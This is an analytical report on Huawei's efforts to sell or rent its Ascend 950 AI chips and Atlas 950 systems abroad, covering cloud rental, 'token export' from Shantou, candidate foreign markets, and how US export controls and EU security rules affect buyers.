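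Small exports still make sense because they take few chips away from customers in China. A system with 1,024 chips uses 0.3% of the 950DTs estimated for 2026, and ten of them would use about 3%. A cloud service can need even fewer, since customers share the chips. In return, Huawei gets working examples to show other buyers and learns which software problems foreign customers run into. Huawei also has a political reason to export. The Straits Times describes it as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad.

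The time needed to prepare a site is another reason to start early. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years to go from an unfinished shell to full operation, so a foreign customer that wants a large system when supply improves in 2029 would have to choose a site and a supplier by about 2027.

Each system abroad also needs engineers, though, and may need many of them, given the trouble outside teams have had with Ascend software. A handful of small installations could cost more to support than they earn. A full Atlas 950 would be much harder to spare, because it would take 2.6% of the year's 950DTs, the same number that eight of the smaller machines use. Huawei would have to take those chips from Chinese customers who are already paying higher prices.

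## Who outside China can buy or rent it?

Customers outside China have been able to rent Ascend 950 chips through Huawei Cloud since 30 November 2026. They can also pay for answers generated on Ascend chips in China. Buying the machine is much harder, and no foreign buyer of either the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD or the 1,024-chip version is publicly known.

How Huawei sells the system determines where the chips and data are kept and who bears the risks. If Huawei ships the hardware, the buyer installs the chips in its own data centre and can keep its data there. But the buyer has already paid for the building and power supply, so it loses money if chips arrive late or spare parts run out. As the owner and user of the chips, it is also the party most exposed to US export controls.

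With cloud rental, Huawei owns the chips and has to replace the ones that fail. The customer's data goes wherever Huawei has put the machines. The customer risks much less money but can lose access if Huawei gives scarce chips to someone else. The customer may also still face legal risk for using the chips.

Chinese officials call the remaining method "token export". A foreign user's request travels to a data centre in China, and only the answer comes back. A Chinese operator pays for the hardware and bears the risk of not getting enough of it. The customer can switch to another provider fairly easily but must comply with its own country's rules on sending data abroad.

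### Where are the cloud service's chips?

Huawei Cloud's chief executive, Peter Zhou, announced the new AI Cluster Service in Shanghai on 18 September. In a press release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Cloud Rolls Out Enterprise AI Products Across the Board* (2026), Huawei promised the service for China on 30 September and for "markets outside China" on 30 November. Huawei kept to both dates, according to TechNode. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes the system behind the service as a cluster of 1,024 cards, so cloud customers also get the smaller version of the Atlas 950.

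Neither the press release nor the reports of the opening name any regions or specify whether any of the chips are outside China. "Available in markets outside China" describes who can sign up, so a customer in Brazil could be renting a machine in Guizhou.

For now, most of the chips are probably in China. Eric Xu said in September that Huawei had supplied only very small quantities of Ascend systems abroad. In June, Mark Chen, who runs Huawei Cloud in Latin America, said the Ascend 950 was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China itself (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Opening the service to every foreign market on the same day is also much easier if the machines stay in China. However, Huawei Cloud already has data centres abroad, and a single 1,024-chip system in one of them would use very little of the year's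 supply.

The location has a limited effect on speed. São Paulo is about 18,000 kilometres from southern China, so a request and its answer would spend at least 180 milliseconds in the fibre. That delay would be annoying in a voice conversation but hardly noticeable in a training run lasting weeks. Location matters much more for a bank or a ministry that has to keep its data in the country.

Huawei doesn't appear to have named a foreign customer for the service. The press release names users of another product, a platform for building AI agents, but they are all Chinese, and the platform isn't due to go on sale abroad until 30 December.

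### How does Shantou export tokens?

In November 2026, a data centre for foreign customers opened with Ascend 950DT chips in Shantou, a port in Guangdong province on China's southern coast. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, puts the centre's cost at 1 billion yuan ($150 million). Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry operates the centre, which is a joint project of Huawei and several other Chinese companies. It is next to a landing station where China Telecom's submarine cables come ashore.

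ServerNews calls the Shantou cluster the first with 950DT chips, but also mentions that Huawei and China Telecom started a cluster with up to 1,024 of them in Shanghai in September. The Shantou cluster is therefore better described as the first built for export.

The cluster is unlikely to be a full Atlas 950, given its reported cost of $150 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, the chips in a full system would alone cost more than that. If half the money went on chips, Shantou would have about 3,750 of them, or fewer if Huawei charged its higher recent price.

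Shantou was exporting tokens before these chips arrived. The local authorities completed what Shantou Daily's *Shantou Pilot Zone for Economic and Cultural Cooperation with Overseas Chinese* (2026) calls China's first city-level commercial system for doing so in April 2026. People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, followed a request through it on 18 May:

1. A user in Singapore switched on an AI toy and asked it for a fairy tale.
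2. The toy sent the recording over the network to a data centre in Shantou.
3. An AI agent there responded within 0.1 seconds. The system recognised the request and sent a story back to the toy within a second.
4. The user asked for more, and five stories used about 100,000 tokens. At 2 yuan per million tokens, the bill came to 0.2 yuan, or 3 US cents.

The data centre serves these requests from a special zone, which the Chinese government approved in 2025 for "processing incoming data" (来数加工). The name adapts an older term for factories that import materials, process them and export the product. The zone has no physical connection to China's domestic internet, and a dedicated channel links it to the international cables. An engineer at China Mobile compared it to a bonded zone, where goods can enter a country and leave again without passing through customs in the usual way. The new cluster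 follows the same model, so it probably uses the same arrangement.

Shantou is a sensible place from which to serve customers in Southeast Asia. Five international cables land there, and the delay to Singapore is 32.7 milliseconds. That is probably the round-trip time, since light would need about 28 milliseconds to go there and back in a straight fibre. DeepSeek's users waited 277 milliseconds for a first token on Ascend 950 chips, so the distance adds little to the wait.

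### Does token export pay?

People's Daily argues that token export turns half a yuan's worth of electricity into 11 yuan of revenue. That comparison leaves out the chips, which cost far more than the electricity. A $20,000 chip used for five years costs $4,000 a year. If it draws 1.6 kilowatts around the clock, its electricity costs about $1,050 a year at half a yuan per kilowatt-hour.

Revenue was still tiny in May. Shantou was exporting about 10 billion tokens a day, up from 100 million in late April. At 2 yuan per million tokens, that would bring in 20,000 yuan ($3,000) a day. To earn back 1 billion yuan in five years at that price, the new cluster would have to sell about 274 billion tokens a day, 27 times what Shantou was exporting in May, even with no running costs.

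The chips could probably process that many tokens. With 3,750 chips, each would have to process about 850 tokens a second, and Huawei's engineers got well over that from the older 910C in tests with DeepSeek-R1. Finding enough customers looks harder. More capable models could sell at a higher price, which would reduce the number of tokens needed.

Some of the early export customers were also Chinese or Chinese-funded. The toy's manufacturer is from Shenzhen, and the customer in Vietnam that People's Daily names is a Chinese-funded maker of optical fibre. The Chinese news site Huanqiu later quoted a Shantou company that sells access to models through a platform in Vietnam. The company said it had signed contracts with about a dozen companies and that about forty more were interested.

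Estimates of the saving vary. The toy manufacturer puts it at more than 30% compared with using computers abroad. The China Mobile engineer says Shantou charges a third to a half of what the main international platforms do, and the head of a local robot company says foreign models cost dozens of times as much. The three are probably comparing different models. Shantou also subsidises 30% of a company's computing costs, up to 500,000 yuan a year, so some of the saving may come from the city's budget.

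Other Chinese cities want the same business. The Lingang district of Shanghai plans to process foreign requests locally and collect payment in China, which would keep the tax revenue in the country. Companies in Lingang have received requests from Cambodia to process cultural data about Angkor for game and film studios, and from Europe and the United States for services in smart devices, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai FTZ's Lingang Special Area to Become Global Hub for Token Services*. In Nanning, near the border with Vietnam, the company Runjian is selling tokens from what it calls a token factory. Neither project is known to depend on Ascend chips.

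For Huawei, token export has a big advantage over selling machines abroad, because the chips never leave China. Huawei can sell them to a Chinese operator, send its own engineers when something breaks, and leave the operator to find foreign users. If those users don't come, the operator may be able to offer the chips to Chinese customers, who are short of them.

### Has anyone abroad bought the hardware?

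Some Ascend systems do stand outside China, but Xu didn't name the countries that have them. The public evidence for particular markets is much weaker:

| Market | Status of Ascend hardware | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Announced, then withdrawn and denied; discussed since | September 2026 |
| Egypt | Discussed | September 2026 |
| Latin America | Discussed | June 2026 |
| South Africa | Offered for sale, no known order | October 2026 |
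| South Korea | Launch planned, no known order | November 2025 |
| Gulf states | Discussed, no known order | July 2025 |
| Europe | Exhibited, no known order | March 2026 |

An announcement isn't proof of a sale, as Malaysia's case shows. In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. Teo's office withdrew the remarks a day later without giving a reason, and Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not sold any Ascend chips there. More than a year later, The Straits Times still named Malaysia, along with Egypt, as a market Huawei was "exploring", which could mean anything from a sales visit to a draft contract.

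Chen confirmed only that Huawei was studying whether to run the new chips in its own cloud and AI services in Latin America, and declined to give a timeline. That would put Ascend hardware in the region, but Huawei would own it. In November, TransMedia's *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas inversiones* (2026), a post on a Chilean technology blog, named four countries for new Huawei data centres with 950DT chips. Huawei doesn't appear to have confirmed this, and Chen's more cautious statement is the better guide, even though it is five months older.

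South Africa has come closest to an ordinary product launch. Clinton George, the Huawei solution architect who spoke near Johannesburg in October, promised the Atlas 950 towards the end of the year and the air-cooled Atlas 850E within weeks. George expected South African users to be keen, according to Gibson, but named no customer. Gibson also reports that the Atlas 950 comes in "either water-cooled or cableless configurations". This is probably a misunderstanding, since Huawei describes both as features of the same machine.

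The head of Huawei's South Korean business said in November 2025 that the company would launch the Ascend 950 there in 2026. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of an older chip, the Ascend 910B, to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia but had not completed a deal. Neither case has led to a publicly known order for the Atlas 950. Huawei first showed the system abroad at a fair in Barcelona, but accounts from the fair mention no European buyer.

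There may well be unannounced orders, since the legal risk may give buyers good reason to keep quiet. But a full Atlas 950 is so large that it would be hard to hide. Huawei doesn't list the full system on its product page, so a foreign buyer would have to negotiate for it separately.

### Why smaller systems may sell better

A large SuperPoD is a risky purchase for a company that has never used Ascend chips. China Securities Journal (2026) reported in July that linked systems of this kind often cost more than 100 million yuan ($15 million) each. Dong Longfei (董龙飞), whom the newspaper interviewed, said a broken card used to affect one eight-card server but can now stop equipment worth 100 million yuan.

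Few buildings are ready for such a system either. 董龙飞 said that an ordinary cabinet in China drew 6 kilowatts two or three years ago, while a dense one can now draw 48. An Atlas 950 cabinet needs about twice that, even in the 64-chip version. The air-cooled Atlas 850E is easier to install and has a lower starting price. The eight chips in its smallest version would cost $160,000 at $20,000 each, and a complete server would cost more.

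In some countries, a full Atlas 950 would take a noticeable share of all data-centre power. Indonesia had about 185 data centres with a total of 274 megawatts in late 2025, according to *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?* (富, 2026), a report for the state-run China Economic Net. The processor cabinets of one full system would need nearly 5% of that power, and the 1,024-chip version would need about 0.6%.

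Most foreign buyers probably don't need thousands of linked chips. Companies in Southeast Asia mainly use AI to recommend products, answer customers' questions and check transactions for fraud. These jobs are all inference, and a single eight-chip server can run a model like DeepSeek's V4-Flash. A buyer that wants to train a very large model would benefit from a larger machine, but could rent one for a few months.

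### What buyers want

Huawei's strongest selling point may be the long wait for other suppliers' chips. US export restrictions have lengthened the wait for high-end AI chips in Vietnam from 8 weeks to 26, according to a report by Asia Times. They have also raised prices, and companies with access to chips abroad now have an advantage over those without.

But Huawei may not deliver any faster. If production takes eight months, as JP Morgan estimates, a buyer whose chips haven't been made yet would wait more than 26 weeks. Chinese customers are also ahead in the queue.

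The 950DT has become more expensive in China, and Huawei hasn't published a price for foreign buyers. Buying exported tokens looks much cheaper than buying the hardware because customers pay only for what they use and the Chinese models are cheap to run.

Building a national AI facility of the kind that companies in Vietnam, Indonesia and Malaysia have chosen costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes at least a year, 富 writes. Neither Huawei nor its potential customers seem to have said publicly whether Chinese banks would lend for Ascend systems, or whether Huawei would lease them. Customers who rent from the cloud or buy tokens don't have to finance a facility. Liew Soung Yue, a dean at Universiti Tunku Abdul Rahman in Malaysia, told China Economic Net that paying by the token gives smaller companies access to systems they couldn't otherwise afford.

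Many customers will decide based on how their data is handled. Buyers first ask where their data goes, according to 富, and more countries are requiring companies to keep data within their borders. Runjian offers to install systems on customers' own premises and is working on encryption that would let it process requests without being able to read them. The encryption isn't ready, and installing a system on the customer's premises brings back most of the costs that token export was supposed to avoid. A hospital would probably object to sending patient records to Shantou, though a toy manufacturer may not mind sending requests for fairy tales there.

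Buyers will also need someone to keep the machines running. George promised South African buyers an appliance set up in advance for more than 60 uses, and pointed to over 2,000 software companies that work with Huawei. An appliance is reasonable for standard jobs, since Huawei can test the exact combination of chip, software and model before delivery. It would help much less with a new model, which may need the kind of source-code changes that Yu had to make. Few companies outside China have engineers who could make them. Andreas Bondan Satriadi, a deputy director at Indonesia's planning ministry, wants partnerships with China to include training for local AI specialists.

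Most of this evidence about buyers comes from Chinese state media or Huawei staff, who have reason to present foreign demand as strong. Vietnam's longer wait is a more convincing reason for interest than any of the quotations. The wait makes a second supplier attractive even if its chips are slower. But companies facing that wait need computing power soon, and Huawei can rent it to them through its cloud sooner than it can build machines for them.

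## How do export controls and security rules affect foreign sales?

The United States claims the power to punish anyone in the world who uses an Ascend chip, but no case against a foreign user is publicly known. European governments have aimed their rules mainly at telecom networks, so a private data centre in the EU can probably still install an Atlas 950 without breaking them. New American restrictions in November 2026 may increase demand for Huawei's chips, but mostly inside China, which would leave fewer for export.

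### How can US law reach a Chinese chip?

The main official text is *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs American export controls. The guidance combines three rules to apply those controls to a chip that Huawei designs, SMIC manufactures and a company in, say, Malaysia buys.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that no one may supply with US-controlled items without a licence. The United States added Huawei to it in May 2019. The listing alone would not affect a chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese company.

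The foreign direct product rules extend US export controls to some chips made abroad, even those with no American parts. They cover a chip if the factory uses certain American software or technology, or machines built with American technology. One version of the rule covers advanced AI chips. Another applies when certain companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, take part in the transaction.

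The Bureau thinks that making an Ascend chip probably required a licence both when Huawei sent the design files to the factory and when the factory sent the finished chips back. If nobody had a licence, those transfers would have violated US law before the chip left China.

General Prohibition 10 extends the legal risk to the buyer. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, transport, store, use or service an item while knowing that it is tied to a violation. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, explains that "knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. Lichtenbaum adds that the Bureau effectively gave the whole industry this knowledge by publishing its view, so buyers can no longer plead ignorance.

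The Bureau had used the same method against Russia. In 2022 it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown there in violation of US controls, and any company that serviced one of them afterwards could be liable. This may work less well for chips, because a server can sit in a locked building for years, while an aircraft has to land and refuel in public.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but not the 950, which Huawei announced four months later. The Bureau says the list is not exhaustive and that the guidance covers any Chinese chip above a performance threshold. US officials measure performance by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the 950DT, that gives 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. The main threshold, set in 2023, is 4,800. Even the slower 950PR on Huawei's Atlas 350 card scores about 6,200,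 so the guidance almost certainly covers both versions of the new chip.

### Two versions of the warning

When the US Commerce Department announced the guidance, it said using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. The Japan Times reported that the department soon changed the statement to refer only to "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs", meaning Chinese AI chips. China had complained that the warning undermined the two countries' recent trade talks in Geneva. After the change, China's Commerce Ministry said only the wording had changed, not the substance, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

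The ministry was mostly right, because General Prohibition 10 is a regulation and a press statement can't change it. The Bureau's guidance still lists fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges as possible penalties. Under the softer wording, a buyer could still show that its chips had a licence. The Bureau tells buyers to ask the supplier to confirm that both steps were authorised, but Huawei is very unlikely to be able to do so.

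The Ascend guidance still appears to be in force, since the Bureau doesn't seem to have withdrawn it. The guidance relies on the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau kept that rule's worldwide scope for AI chips when it rewrote part of its chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The closest recent enforcement case involved a supplier, not a user of Ascend chips. *The U.S. Trade Sanctions Are Harming Everyone Else Except Huawei* (Sohail, 2026) reported in June that a foreign company had received a multi-million-dollar fine for supplying parts, apparently to Huawei. The lack of cases against users could mean that the Bureau isn't looking for them, or that there are very few to find, since Eric Xu says Huawei has sent only very small quantities abroad.

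### What would a data centre risk?

Suppose a Malaysian company runs 2,000 Nvidia B300s and wants to add an Atlas 950 with 1,024 Ascend chips. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, its Nvidia chips cost $80 million and the Ascend chips would cost about $20 million.

The legal risk starts before delivery, because US rules also forbid negotiating a prohibited deal. A bank that finances the chips or a freight company that transports them could also break the rules. The Bureau has promised not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, such as taking it apart, but that promise wouldn't cover a trial with paying customers.

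The United States can cut a foreign company off from American goods by putting it on the Entity List or denying it export privileges, even if the company has no staff or money in the US and its people would be hard to fine or imprison. Nvidia could then no longer sell it new GPUs, and other suppliers would need a licence to send it American parts or software. The company would risk an $80 million business to add a $20 million one. A state-owned operator with no American equipment would have much less to lose. US controls therefore probably deter the companies with the most experience of running AI chips. Huawei needs such customers because outside teams have found its software hard to use.

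The Malaysian company's suppliers might pull out before Washington did anything. Bureau officials have told industry groups that sending a component for someone else to build into a server with an Ascend chip would put the exporter at risk. They also count updates for software that supports the chip as "servicing" it. Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis for this unclear, because a company that sells a component isn't using or servicing the chip. But a supplier's lawyers may well advise against taking the risk.

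An owner that later wanted to get rid of its Ascend chips would also face difficulty, because the prohibition covers selling, removing and disposing of an item. In principle, the owner would first have to ask the Bureau for a waiver.

The company would have less at stake if it rented chips or bought only the answers:

| Arrangement | What the company would do with the chips | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
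| Buys an Atlas 950 | Buy, store and use them | Highest |
| Houses machines that Huawei owns | Store them, and perhaps service them | High, even if it never runs a program on them |
| Rents chips in China | Use them remotely | Unclear |
| Buys tokens | Receive answers from a Chinese operator that uses them | Probably lowest |

In 2009 and again in 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security took the position that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This position helps the provider more than the customer, because General Prohibition 10 forbids the use of an item whether or not anything crosses a border, and someone who rents a chip and runs programs on it is arguably using it. A customer who only buys tokens from an AI model has a better defence,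 because the operator chooses the chips and may not tell the customer which ones they are. No official text seems to settle either case.

In practice, renting is safer than buying mainly because the customer can stop the same day if the US government objects, with no hardware to dispose of and no loan to repay.

A joint venture with Huawei could be riskier than an ordinary purchase. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that extends the controls on listed companies to firms they own at least half of, then suspended it. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the Bureau extended it, according to its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). If the rule is back in force, a local joint venture that is at least half owned by Huawei faces the same restrictions as Huawei.

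Buyers also face some legal risk in China. In May 2025, China's Commerce Ministry threatened legal action against anyone who enforces the American restrictions on Huawei's chips, according to *Tensions flare between the US and China over Huawei's AI chips*. A company with business in China might face legal trouble there if it ordered an Atlas 950 and then cancelled because of US law, so it would be safer not to order one in the first place.

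### What do European rules cover?

The EU's rules on Huawei began with mobile networks. In 2020, EU governments agreed on a "toolbox" of 5G security measures, including limits on high-risk suppliers, but each country could decide how far to apply them. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act (CSA2). *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) describes the proposal as the natural next step. The act would give mobile operators 36 months to remove equipment from suppliers that the EU considers high-risk.

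Operators and governments have both resisted. The chief executives of 17 European telecom companies warned that removing the equipment could use up the money they need for 5G and 6G, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the operators have an obvious reason to worry about the cost. EU member states want a deadline that can vary with the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

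At the end of November 2026, member states reportedly also dropped a power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, notes that it could have applied to any country outside the EU, though most people expected it to target China. Huawei could still be affected, since Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that Chinese equipment makers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. The act is still a draft, and the European Parliament must also agree to it.

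An Atlas 950 that runs language models in its own building isn't part of a mobile network, so neither the toolbox nor the 36-month deadline should apply to it. The distinction is harder to draw for the carriers Huawei addressed in Barcelona, which could use the same machine to answer customers' questions and to manage their networks. A regulator might reasonably treat a machine that manages a network as part of it.

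The draft act may also reach AI data centres directly. A Chinese trade body, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026), complains that the act would exclude high-risk suppliers from 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport. The EU's existing cybersecurity directive also covers 18 sectors, one of which includes cloud and data-centre companies. If the final act uses the same list and covers AI hardware, a European cloud company that installed an Atlas 950 now might later have to remove it. The risk of a ban within a few years could deter a buyer almost as much as a ban today, because the machine needs time to earn back its cost.

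Spain, the host of the Barcelona fair, has been one of the EU countries more relaxed about Huawei. A 2022 decree lets its government designate high-risk 5G suppliers, but it had apparently not named any by the end of 2025. In 2025 the Interior Ministry gave Huawei contracts worth about €12 million to store recordings from court-ordered wiretaps, and senior Republicans in Congress asked for a review of American intelligence-sharing with Spain. That August, the Spanish government cancelled a €10 million contract to put Huawei equipment in a network for universities and research centres. Neither case involved AI chips, but they suggest that American pressure may matter more to a public buyer in Spain than any Spanish ban.

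### What changed in November 2026?

On 16 November the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American AI chips. On 17 November Nvidia separately announced that it had stopped shipping the H200, an older AI chip, to China.

The US government's new rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies legally rent advanced chips in data centres owned by someone else, for example in Malaysia. Exporters already needed a licence to send those chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them in May. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to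 China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre if the supplier knows it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese-owned companies. The limit is 12 million on the Bureau's performance scale, which is about 760 H200s or 86 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, slightly more than one rack. Data centres that work together as one system count together. Those that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Applications get a case-by-case review, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

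The Bureau also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The Bureau is threatening import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200 to China was, at least formally, its own. The US government had eased its policy in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal for H200 licences with case-by-case review. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that Washington could collect a 25% tariff. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*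 (2026), a Reuters report, ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy them, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for stopping and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

One plausible reason Nvidia halted H200 sales to China is that Beijing had restricted imports. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China would not approve large shipments. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) instead connects the decision to politics in Washington, reporting that Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had just resigned as chief executive amid scrutiny of an affair with the head of a company the US was investigating over chip smuggling. Both explanations could be true.

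### Will Chinese companies buy more Ascend chips?

They will probably want more, but Huawei can't supply many more soon. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, expects the remote-access ban to hurt China's AI industry in the short term and speed up the development of Chinese alternatives, according to ServerNews.

The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100, so it takes roughly two Ascend 950s to replace one H200 at peak FP8 speed. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Replacing one company's H200s would take 20,000 of Huawei's chips, or about 6% of the 950DTs it is likely to make in 2026. To match the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Huawei would need 1.2 million chips, more than all the 950s Epoch AI expects it to make this year.

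Nvidia's sales to China had been recovering before the halt. The $2.4 billion was well over double the previous quarter's figure and not far below the $3 billion a quarter that Huawei expects to average from its own AI chips. So a large competitor has left the market, at least for now. But Huawei is already short of chips, so the new demand will probably lead mostly to longer waits and higher prices.

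The remote-access rule should push demand in the same direction, but more slowly. A Chinese company can apply for a licence or rent less than the limit, and the rule exempts recommendation systems. That exemption is bad for Huawei, which designed the 950PR partly for such systems. Moving the training of a large model from rented Nvidia chips to Ascend also takes months of engineering. The deadline is in February, so any effect on Huawei's sales would show up in 2027 at the earliest.

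All of this hurts foreign buyers of Ascend chips, because every chip that Tencent or another Chinese company buys in place of Nvidia's is one that Huawei can't export. The one exception may be a Malaysian data centre that loses the right to serve Chinese tenants with American chips. It could install Ascend chips for them instead, but it would then face the legal risk of using Ascend. No data centre there appears to have announced such a plan.

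### How do the two governments promote their own systems?

The US government is trying to sell American AI abroad while restricting chip exports. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software, with support from government lenders. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates to a more favoured country group, making more licence exceptions available there. In its press release on the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau still said it wanted to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

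These policies can work together if the government quickly approves licences for buyers it trusts. Otherwise, American diplomats will recommend chips to companies in countries such as Brazil or Thailand while the Commerce Department withholds the licences to export them.

China has fewer chips to offer, so its government supports token export instead, as in the special zone in Shantou. In July 2025 the government also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, which it presented as a way to share AI with developing countries. These efforts don't supply the Atlas 950 to foreign customers, but a government that already uses Chinese models through a Chinese operator may be more willing to consider Chinese hardware later.

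### Do the controls hand foreign markets to Huawei?

Jensen Huang has been the best-known critic of the controls. In April 2026 Huang told an interviewer that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. That remark was about China. But Nvidia has worried about other countries too, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* described its concern in 2025 that restrictions there would let Chinese AI platforms fill the gap. The argument needs four premises:

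1. Foreign buyers would choose Nvidia if they could get its chips.
2. Huawei can supply them if Nvidia can't.
3. Huawei's systems are good enough for their needs.
4. Early customers get locked in, so Nvidia can't easily win them back.

Buyers do seem to prefer Nvidia. No buyer outside China is known to have bought an Atlas 950, even though the wait for high-end chips in Vietnam has more than tripled. But this also weakens Huang's argument, because companies so far seem to be waiting for American chips rather than switching. Instead of waiting, a Malaysian start-up could rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, because the new licence requirement exempts American companies. It could also buy AI computing from AMD or Google. Huang's supporters could fairly reply that each new restriction makes governments more nervous about depending on Washington, and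 some may choose a slower chip as a result.

The argument is currently weakest on supply. In *China's AI chip deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations disputes that Huawei can compete with Nvidia in volume, and Xu has more or less agreed by putting Chinese customers first.

In the long run, controls that keep Nvidia out of China could help Huawei export. Chinese customers are buying Huawei's chips, training engineers to use them and fixing its software. If supply catches up with demand around 2029, as Xu expects, Huawei could enter foreign markets with a much better product than it has now. Some US senators want to prevent this by making the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

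DeepSeek's live service suggests that Huawei's Ascend 950 is good enough for inference, which is all that most companies in Southeast Asia need. There is no comparable evidence for training. In April 2025 Huang told reporters that Huawei had made "enormous progress", according to NTD's *US Issues Huawei Chips Warning, Signaling New AI Diffusion Rule*, but he was arguing for looser controls and so had a reason to praise the competitor.

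Nvidia's history suggests how foreign customers could become locked in to Huawei. Developers wrote programs for CUDA, and those programs ran best on Nvidia's chips, so later developers bought Nvidia's chips too. A foreign company that hired engineers to write kernels for Ascend might likewise find it expensive to leave. However, PyTorch and DeepSeek's serving software already work with both companies' chips, which makes switching cheaper in both directions. A customer that switched to Nvidia could also reuse a liquid-cooled building, but not the Atlas 950's links and cabinets. Customers who buy tokens are the least locked in, since they can often move to another provider by changing a few lines of code.

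Many supporters of controls would accept some lost sales anyway. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman whose bill on remote access has passed the House, argues that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions. If the main aim is to slow Chinese AI, a few Ascend systems in Africa or Latin America may be acceptable, especially when building them takes chips away from Chinese labs. Huang puts more weight on which country's technology the rest of the world uses, so the two sides could agree on all four premises and still disagree about the policy.
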